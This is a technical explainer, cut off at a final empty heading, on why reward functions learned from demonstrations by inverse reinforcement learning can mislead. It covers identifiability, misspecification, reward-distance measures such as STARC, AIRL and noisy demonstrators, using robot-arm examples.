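# Why reward functions learned from expert demonstrations are unreliable

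## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from recordings of an expert performing a task. The goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or transition; the agent aims to maximise the total. Ordinary reinforcement learning works out behaviour from a given reward function, whereas an IRL algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. According to a 2024 McGill University lecture, the idea dates to 1964, when Kalman posed the inverse problem for optimal control, and its modern form to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000).

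People usually infer a reward from demonstrations so that they can train a machine on it. But a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained from scratch on the learned reward often does the task badly, especially in new surroundings, even when it collects plenty of reward. Understanding why requires knowing how the inference works and what assumptions it relies on.

### The decision process

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup to a table. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of:

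- A set of states. Here a state would record the arm's joint angles, the tilt of the cup and the positions of nearby objects.
- A set of actions, such as small movements of each joint.
- A transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. The gripper may slip, so one action can have several outcomes. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.
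- A distribution of starting states.
- A reward function R, perhaps +10 when the cup stands on the table, −5 for a spill and −0.1 for every step that passes.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

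G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

One policy is better than another if it has a higher expected return. Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q⋆.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as follows. An unknown reward R has given rise to a policy π in some environment, and an observer who sees π must find a reward as similar as possible to R. In practice, observers don't see π itself, only a finite set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions (or images) from the expert doing the task.

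### Why infer a reward at all

Writing a reward by hand is hard even for people who do the task well. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for "driving well", which would have to weigh following distance, speed, lane preference, pedestrians and other factors. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right.

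The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which fits a function to predict the expert's action from the state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes its main weakness, covariate shift. Small prediction errors lead the robot into states that the expert never visited, where the function has no training data, and the errors compound.

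A reward, unlike a copied policy, is meant to carry over to new conditions. If the table moves, or a different arm has to do the carrying, one can optimise the same reward again to get suitable behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues for IRL on these grounds, describing the reward as the most succinct and transferable description of the task. The idea can work at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. That is close to a best case, though, because the demonstrations came from the same kinds of travellers and roads that the recommendations were meant for.

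### Matching feature totals

Ng and Russell began with the strictest behavioural model, meaning the strictest assumption about how the demonstrator's policy depends on the reward: the expert is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions and Pₐ the matrix under some alternative action a. The expert's long-run value in each state is then (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robotics lecture, optimality requires that no alternative lead to states of higher value on average, so for every a:

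(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Any R that satisfies these inequalities explains the behaviour, including R = 0, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore had to add their own preferences for small, simple rewards and for rewards that make the expert's choice much better than the next-best action.

Abbeel and Ng changed the target. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s). For the cup, a feature might be "tilted more than ten degrees" or "above the laptop". (A lecture from the University of Washington (2020) describes a robot that had to hold a cup upright and keep it away from electronics, with about 95 such yes-or-no features.) The expected return of a policy is then w · μ(π), where

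μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

is the policy's discounted total of each feature. The totals contain everything about the policy that matters to the reward.

The algorithm builds up a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one whose feature totals it computes. It then finds the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin. If that margin is below a tolerance ε, it stops. Otherwise it trains a policy that is optimal for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. At the end, some mixture of the policies has feature totals within ε of the expert's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mixture's return is then within ε of the expert's for every permitted w, including the true one, even though the true w is unknown.

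The expert's totals have to come from demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng prove that m of them suffice, with probability 1 − δ, when

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. It is a worst-case figure. Their own driving experiment had 15 features and used one two-minute drive for each driving style.

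### A probability for every reward

Strict optimality is brittle. If the expert once takes a clearly worse action, the true reward no longer satisfies the inequalities. Ramachandran and Amir replaced it with Boltzmann rationality, under which actions of higher value are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′))

The temperature parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one with probability 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5.

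Bayes' rule then turns a prior belief about rewards, P(R), into a posterior given the demonstrated pairs of states and actions:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

The output is a probability distribution over reward functions, which suits the problem because the same behaviour can fit several rewards. In Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, the expert's behaviour fits a high reward at any one of three states. They also prove that a designer who wants a single policy should choose the one that is optimal for the posterior mean of the reward, because it has the smallest expected loss. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect artificial experts, their method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's and produced better policies.

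Sampling from the posterior is computationally demanding because each candidate reward requires evaluating Q⋆, which involves solving a decision process. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a sampler that needs much less computation per step, and extended this kind of sampling to continuous state spaces.

### Maximum entropy

Matching the expert's feature totals leaves a choice open, since many policies and mixtures of policies have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle it with the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions over trajectories with the right totals, take the one that is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

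P(ζ | w) ∝ exp(w · f(ζ))

where f(ζ) is the sum of features along trajectory ζ. To fit the weights, the algorithm maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient is simply the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals that the current model predicts. If the expert spends less time above the laptop than the model does, the weight on "above the laptop" goes down.

The maximum entropy model can differ from Boltzmann rationality when routes overlap. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses action by action splits evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The same behaviour can therefore lead to different inferred rewards under the two models.

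"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a plain estimate of the fastest route. The differences are statistically significant, but the test measures how well the model predicts the same drivers on the same roads, and a reward with the wrong weights can still predict those routes well.

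When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 formula is only an approximation. Later work replaced it with maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the most popular formulation of IRL. The demonstrator now maximises expected return plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping the policy random. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form with 1/α in place of β, but with a "soft" value in place of Q⋆:

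Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σₐ′ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′)/α)]

Skalse and Abate motivate the bonus by arguing that someone who expects to make mistakes avoids plans that a single mistake would ruin. Their example is a traveller who prefers a slightly slower direct train to a faster journey with tight connections.

Economists derive the same choice probabilities from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all their reasons. Because the probabilities are the same under both assumptions, they cannot be used to tell a mistake from a hidden reason.

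### Training a reward and a policy together

Solving the decision process for every candidate reward is hopeless for a robot that sees through a camera. Adversarial methods avoid it by training a reward, usually a neural network, and a policy in alternation. One common objective is

max over R, min over π:  E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ R] − E_π[Σₜ γᵗ (R + αH)]

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice in each state. One update adjusts the reward so that demonstrations score higher than the policy's own trajectories. The next uses reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score. This is the maximum-entropy gradient again, with sampled trajectories standing in for an exact solution. Guided Cost Learning, an early relative, worked along these lines: *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) describes it as a neural-network reward combined with reinforcement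 learning that moves a baseline policy towards higher reward.

Some methods train a classifier to estimate the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert rather than the policy, and they set the policy's reward to log D − log(1 − D). Once the policy matches the expert perfectly, the best possible classifier outputs one half everywhere. The reward is then zero everywhere, so it is of no use for training anything else.

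### Imitating the expert and learning what the expert wants

So "success" in this field can mean either imitating the demonstrator or finding out what they want. Skalse and Abate point out that for imitation, it does not fundamentally matter whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help the imitation. It matters a great deal if the aim is to find out what someone wants. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the policy, and they say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward.

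Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows that a learned policy can match a demonstration even when the demonstration doesn't support the learned reward. One of them drove a simulated car in five styles, and for each style they ran 30 iterations and picked a policy by inspection. All five policies recognisably reproduced the intended style. In one style the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the learned policy did the same, with a collision total of 0.054 against the driver's 0.060. But the learned reward gave the middle lane a weight of +0.81, the left lane −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, while driving off the road on either side had a weight of about −0.01. Nothing in the demonstration supports ranking the verge above the left and right lanes, because the driver never left the middle lane. The ranking did no harm while the middle lane was open, but if that lane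 were closed, a new policy trained on these weights would be rewarded more for driving on the verge than in either remaining lane.

Reusing a reward in a new setting is therefore much closer to the second aim than to the first, because the reward has to be accurate in situations that the demonstrations do not contain.

### What every inference takes for granted

Each of these methods assumes that the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward in the way the behavioural model specifies, and that the learner has an accurate model of the environment, including the transition function and the discount factor. They also assume that the learner can express the true reward, for example as a weighted sum of the chosen features, and that there are enough demonstrations covering enough of the relevant situations. Finally, they assume that the optimisation works, both in fitting the reward and in training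 a policy on it. If any of these assumptions is false, the learned reward or the policy trained on it can be wrong, even if the reward fits the demonstrations well.

The faults described below are of three kinds, which need different remedies. One is noise, meaning random departures of the demonstrations from what the expert intended. For example, the demonstrator's hand shakes and tilts the cup a little, sometimes left and sometimes right. A behavioural model such as Boltzmann rationality allows for some noise, and more demonstrations help to average it out.

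Misspecification means that the learner's assumptions rule out the truth. Suppose the gripper sometimes slips, so the demonstrator moves slowly, but the learner's transition function doesn't include slipping. The learner then infers that the demonstrator prefers to move slowly. More demonstrations only increase its confidence in this wrong answer. Some misspecification is almost certain with human demonstrators because, as Skalse and Abate note, human data differ observably from data simulated under the standard behavioural models.

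Even when the demonstrations are flawless and every assumption is true, several rewards fit the same behaviour equally well, however much of it one observes. This problem is called ambiguity, or partial identifiability. For example, if the shortest path to the table goes round the laptop, an observer cannot tell from a thousand perfect deliveries whether the demonstrator cares about the laptop or only about the time.

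## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The simplest example of partial identifiability is the zero reward, which fits anything an optimal expert might do. It doesn't fit a Boltzmann-rational expert unless they choose actions uniformly at random, but another uninformative reward does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1, the reward R(s, a) = log π(a | s) always fits. The soft value of each state is then log Σₐ exp(log π(a | s)) = log 1 = 0, so future states don't affect the choice of action, and the predicted probability of each action is exp(log π(a | s)) = π(a | s). An algorithm could learn this reward by behavioural cloning, without inferring anything about what the expert wants, and more data from the same environment could not rule it out.

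### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later in time. Take any function Φ that assigns a number (a "potential") to each state, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 10 when the cup is halfway to the table and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99. The robot earns an extra 9.9 on reaching the halfway point and loses 10 on leaving it. If it leaves one step later, discounting shrinks that loss to 9.9, so the two cancel. Along any trajectory, all the extra rewards cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

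Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1) in every state. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel-behaviour models, warns that constant shifts are harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. If the episode ends when the cup reaches the table, a bonus of +1 per step would reward the robot for delaying.

A second change redistributes reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same:

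E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)], with S′ drawn from τ(s, a)

If lifting the cup fast causes a spill 10% of the time, and the penalty for a spill is 5, the expected penalty for a fast lift is 0.5. The demonstrator would behave identically if the penalty were instead 0.5 for every fast lift, whether or not it caused a spill. Redistribution can also assign any reward to transitions that never occur.

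The third change, multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, leaves optimal policies optimal. Doubling the reward makes a Boltzmann-rational policy less noisy, but halving the inverse temperature β exactly cancels this effect. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) fixes the temperature at 1 because the data cannot separate it from the scale of the reward.

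Skalse and Abate proved exactly which changes an observer can detect under each of the standard behavioural models:

| Change to the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy demonstrator, temperature known |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Redistribution over next states | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Positive scaling | Undetectable | Detectable |
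| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal | Undetectable | Detectable |

The last row covers many possible changes to the reward. Any function ψ of the state can serve as the new optimal values, provided the new rewards make E[R′ + γψ(S′)] equal to ψ(s) for the actions that were optimal and smaller, by any amount, for all the others. An observer watching an optimal demonstrator can therefore learn which action is best, but not by how much or how the remaining actions compare. If several actions tie for best and the demonstrator always takes the same one, the observer cannot even recover the full set of optimal policies.

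Noisy behaviour is more informative because the frequency of a mistake depends on its cost. Under Boltzmann rationality,

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β (Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, b))

With β = 1, a demonstrator who picks the better of two routes 90% of the time values it about 2.2 higher than the other, and one who picks it 99% of the time values it about 4.6 higher. An optimal demonstrator would pick it every time in both cases. These estimates hold only if the demonstrator's mistakes follow the formula.

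Skalse and Abate's proofs assume finitely many states, all reachable. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions, which are closer to what a robot deals with. In that setting, the reward is also undetermined in states that the expert's policy has no chance of reaching.

### Same environment, harmless ambiguity

This ambiguity matters little if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a given transition function and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator determines the reward up to these transformations. So a learner with the right model and unlimited data learns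 a reward that ranks every policy correctly in that environment, though some shapings make a reward slower to optimise than others.

Under the maximum causal entropy model, even the transcript reward log π gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed.

Demonstrations from an optimal expert guarantee only that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, provided the observer sees every optimal action. The learned reward may still rank all other policies wrongly. This matters in practice because training rarely finds an exact optimum, and a policy that is slightly suboptimal under the learned reward could be far from optimal under the true one.

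### New environment, harmful ambiguity

If lifting slowly in the fast-lift example never spills but takes ten extra steps, each with a penalty of 0.1, then the slow lift has a penalty of 1, leaving aside the rest of the task. The fast lift's penalty averages 0.5, so the expert lifts fast. Now the gripper wears out and fast lifts spill half the time. Under the true reward, the average penalty for a fast lift rises to 2.5, and the robot should slow down. The reward that gives every fast lift a flat penalty of 0.5 fits the expert's behaviour equally well, but a new policy trained on it will keep lifting fast and spilling because that penalty hasn't changed.

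Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions can fit the same observed policy and yet rank policies in arbitrarily close to opposite orders once the transition function changes. Such a pair exists for any observed policy and any change to the transition function, however small, even if it affects only one state. This holds for all three standard behavioural models.

Their example is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it ends up directly right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. One reward could give +1 for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for a move directly right and +2 for either diagonal move, which also averages +1. If both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left, the robot behaves identically under both. If the grid stops being slippery, the robot goes right under the first reward but left under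 the second.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Shaping terms that cancel at γ = 0.99 leave a remainder at γ = 0.95, and because the potential can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward.

These worst-case theorems establish that bad rewards fit the data, not that an algorithm will choose one. Skalse and Abate note that the prospects can be better if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm is biased towards simple rewards. On the grid, this bias would favour the correct reward, since "+1 for ending further right" is simpler than the alternative. But it wouldn't help with the gripper, because "a penalty of 5 per spill" and "a penalty of 0.5 per fast lift" are about equally simple.

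### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Euclidean distance, which treats each reward function as a list of numbers, is a misleading measure of how far a learned reward is from the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain why in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If a reward is multiplied by a tiny number, the result is very close to its own negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by a million moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies.

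The STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison") removes the irrelevant differences first. There is a family of such distances, and the usual version has three steps:

1. Among all rewards that differ from R by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, which removes the scale. (If the length is zero, leave it alone.)
3. Do the same to the second reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

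Consider a single choice between three routes, A, B and C, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. In a one-state problem like this, the first step amounts to subtracting the mean, which gives (1, 0, −1). The second step gives roughly (0.71, 0, −0.71). Here is how some other rewards compare with it:

| Rewards for A, B, C | Euclidean distance from (3, 2, 1) | STARC distance from (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 33.7 | 0 |
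| 3, 1, 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.8 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. The middle row has a distance of 0.5 even though route A is best under both rewards, because STARC compares the whole ranking, not only the top.

The distance is useful because it bounds regret. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of π under the true reward R₁, and suppose that the learned reward R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then the true loss from switching from π₁ to π₂ satisfies

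J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U. There is also a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies that R₂ ranks in this way, the loss is at least a constant L times the same product. So a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The constants depend on the environment, however, so a distance of 0.1 does not mean a loss of at most 10%.

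An older measure, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It also ignores differences in shaping and scale, and it doesn't depend on the transition function. The paper proves a regret bound for optimal policies. It also reports that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in environments not used to learn the reward.

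*STARC* (2023) defines regret more broadly, to cover a switch between any two policies, and proves that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret in this sense. In its experiments, STARC distances often tracked worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC did, and more closely than DARD, a 2022 measure that partly accounts for the dynamics but has no regret bound.

STARC is precise because it compares rewards in one fixed environment. The robot's two rewards are at distance 0 on the slippery floor and 1 on the dry floor, so a good score in the training environment is no evidence about the score in another environment. Both measures also require the true reward, so researchers can use them in theorems and benchmarks but not to check a robot whose true reward is unknown.

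### Settling the reward by assumption

Economists usually pick out one reward by normalising: they assume that they know the reward of one reference action in every state, typically zero for doing nothing. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, presents this approach as the classical identification result of Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises it to any known average,

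Σₐ μ(a | s) R(s, a) = g(s)

where μ is a chosen reference distribution over actions and g is the assumed average reward in each state. Together with the demonstrator's policy and the transition function, this determines a unique reward. For the robot arm, one might assume that holding still earns −0.1 everywhere. If that is wrong in some states (say, because holding still above the laptop is worse), the method still returns a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly, but it is the wrong one, and the error can show up as soon as the dynamics change.

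Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restricted the form of the reward instead. Their adversarial method, AIRL, gives the classifier that separates expert from policy a particular structure:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Unlike the classifier-based reward described earlier, f does not vanish once the policy matches the expert, so there is something left to reuse. Unfortunately, if f can be any function of state and action, it converges to log π, the transcript reward again. AIRL therefore splits it up:

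f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here h is meant to capture the shaping term, and g, which depends only on the state, is the reward to keep. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, then g recovers the true reward and h the optimal value function, each up to a constant.

Shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics when the reward can depend on s, a and s′. It needs removing when the reward is written in terms of s and a alone, because such a reward has to replace Φ(s′) with its average under the old dynamics, and that average is wrong once the dynamics change. A reward that depends only on the state cannot include this average, which depends on the action.

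The proof also requires the environment to meet a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of these links must connect all the states. A chessboard on which a robot moves one square up, down, left or right at each step fails this condition. Every move changes the colour of the robot's square, so no square leads to both a black square and a white one. The condition holds if the robot can also stand still.

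Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version, whose reward depended only on the state, recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transition probabilities. When the reward could also depend on the action, the retrained policy did only slightly better than random. In a second test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall moved between training and testing. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. The alternatives had learned to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

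Their hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant". They learned a reward from an intact ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy. These are the mean scores over five runs:

| What they used on the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Guided cost learning, adversarial version, state-only reward | −43.4 |
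| Policy copied from the intact ant by adversarial imitation | −58.8 |

The ant trained on the AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, while the other two learned methods failed to move it forwards. The AIRL reward did transfer, but the ant scored only 41% of what it scored when trained on the true reward, and the demonstrations came from a simulated expert trained on that same true reward.

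Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance when the environment stays the same. On the simulated half-cheetah, a standard running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward. If the expert cares about actions, for example about using little force, a state-only reward can't represent that preference.

### Watching the expert in several environments

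An observer can also narrow down the reward by changing the environment and watching again. Suppose the expert uses both the good gripper and the worn one. An expert who minds spills switches to slow lifts when the gripper wears out, whereas one who merely dislikes fast lifts keeps lifting at the same speed. Watching the expert use both grippers can therefore distinguish two rewards that fit the behaviour equally well when only one gripper is used.

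Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity in this way. For rewards that depend only on state and action, the argument is short. In a single environment, any reward that fits as well as the true one differs from it by c(s) − γE[c(s′)] for some function c of the state. To survive in two environments, the same difference must take this form in both:

c₁(s) − γE₁[c₁(s′)] = c₂(s) − γE₂[c₂(s′)] for every state and action

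where E₁ and E₂ average over next states in the first and second environment. Constant functions always satisfy this equation, so a constant shift remains possible. If the two environments differ enough, nothing else does. Rawat and Rust describe a further result, from 2022, that does not need to pin the reward down: if the transition matrices of the environments are linearly independent, the learned reward transfers anyway.

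If the second gripper is only slightly worse than the first, the expert's behaviour barely changes, and it takes a great many demonstrations to see the difference. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which it observes the expert. The method is meant for settings such as a robotics lab, where changing an object's mass or friction is easy but every demonstration needs a skilled operator.

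The algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the choice of environment. It then measures how much the optimal policy in each environment would change if the reward changed slightly. It picks the environment where the optimal policy depends most on aspects of the reward that are still uncertain, requests a few demonstrations there, updates the estimate and repeats.

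The loss from using the learned reward in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although the bound on the length of the initial phase does. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

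The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that it is the same in every environment, and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known temperature. Villin and colleagues show that an expert who departs from that model adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. For an environment outside the available set, the bound also includes a bias that further demonstrations cannot remove, because the best policy there may depend on a part of the reward that never affected the expert's behaviour in the available environments.

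## Random errors in the demonstrations

People rarely demonstrate a task exactly as they intend to. For example, a hand carrying a cup might slip, or overshoot and come back. The problem is worse with robots, because the demonstrator usually has to steer the arm remotely (teleoperation) or push it through the motion by hand (kinesthetic teaching). *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) points out that some people who perform a task well themselves struggle to demonstrate it using these methods. Datasets also often combine demonstrations from operators of different skill levels.

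Sensors add errors too, so even a correct demonstration can be recorded incorrectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) considers a learner that observes the expert through a microphone, sometimes with a camera as well. The method keeps a probability distribution over what the expert might have done, rather than only the most likely trajectory, and alternates between refining this distribution and fitting the reward. It needs a model of each sensor's errors.

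### How β absorbs mistakes

Boltzmann rationality allows for occasional slips, but the learner has to choose a value for β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. With unlimited data, a wrong value does no harm as long as the demonstrator's real β is the same everywhere. Since β and the scale of the reward can offset each other, a learner that assumes β̂ instead of β can fit the data exactly with

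R̂ = (β / β̂) R

If the real β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If it assumes too high a β, it infers rewards that are too small. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) illustrates this with an expert who always goes to the better of two end states. The less randomness the learner assumes (the higher the β), the smaller the difference it infers between the two states' rewards.

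With few demonstrations, β̂ matters more, because it determines how much weight each choice carries. Suppose the demonstrator makes a mistake that loses 1 unit of reward. Ghosal and colleagues' bound implies that this choice has a probability of at most exp(−β̂) under the true reward, which is 37% at β̂ = 1 but 0.7% at β̂ = 5. A learner that overestimates β therefore comes close to rejecting the true reward after a single mistake, in favour of one under which the mistake was the right choice. Underestimating β is safer. The learner needs more demonstrations to narrow down the reward, but if the demonstrator is perfect, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β̂.

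Ghosal and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where the learner weighed 1,000 candidate rewards using five pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was very noisy, assuming β̂ = 1 led to clearly worse policies than using the correct value. Estimating β beforehand removed most of this difference. They had the simulated person pursue four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and chose the β̂ that best fitted the results. If β can't be estimated this way, they recommend erring towards a low β̂.

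### Uneven noise

A single value of β is a poor description of someone who is careful in some situations and careless in others. Suppose a remote operator can see the cup well while grasping it, but a shelf partly blocks the view near the laptop. Treat each as a separate one-step choice between a better and a worse action:

| | Grasping the cup | Passing the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| True gap in reward between the two actions | 1 | 2 |
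| Operator's β | 5 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds of the better action (β × gap) | 5 | 1 |
| How often the operator chooses it | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap inferred by a learner assuming β = 1 | 5 | 1 |

The learner identifies the better action in both places, so the robot will take both when it can. But the learner ranks the two gaps in the wrong order. If a new cup forces the robot to choose between a good grasp and a safe route past the laptop, it will choose the good grasp, although the safe route is worth twice as much.

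More demonstrations only reinforce the mistake. Choosing a different constant β̂ doesn't correct it either, because the inferred gaps are 5/β̂ and 1/β̂, which are always in the ratio five to one. Although each slip is random, the model is misspecified because it wrongly assumes that slips are equally likely everywhere.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing β with a function of the state, β(s). With one demonstrator, the learner still can't separate β(s) from the gap, because the choices depend only on their product. Log-odds of 5 could come from a gap of 1 and a β of 5, or from a gap of 5 and a β of 1. Lerner suggests pooling demonstrations from several people who share a goal but are careless in different states. Even then, the learner needs some assumption about how carelessness varies, since halving a gap and doubling everyone's β in that state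 leaves every choice probability the same. Lerner did not run the main experiments planned for the idea.

The same difficulty arises when a learner combines datasets. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that recordings from different experts or institutions can have different effective temperatures, and that a wrong temperature may affect both the reward and the policy later trained on it. Its analysis still treats the temperature as known, as is conventional.

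### Why some noise helps

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's mistakes show how much better one action is than another, whereas perfect choices show only which is better. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that, for any number of candidate rewards, there are one-state problems with two actions in which the Boltzmann policy identifies the true reward exactly and the perfect policy gives no information about it.

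Choices with too much noise are also uninformative. The Fisher information that one choice provides about the size of the gap is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better action. For a gap of 1, this is 0.20 at β = 1, peaks at about 0.44 near β = 2.4 and falls to 0.005 at β = 10. The most informative β is higher for smaller gaps.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 random environments with 10 states and 64 candidate rewards. After 30 recorded steps, the learner identified the true reward better when the simulated demonstrator made some random errors (β = 10) than when it made none. However, the learner was given the true β. In the laptop example, the operator's mistakes are just as informative, but a learner with the wrong β interprets them incorrectly.

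### Human and simulated demonstrators

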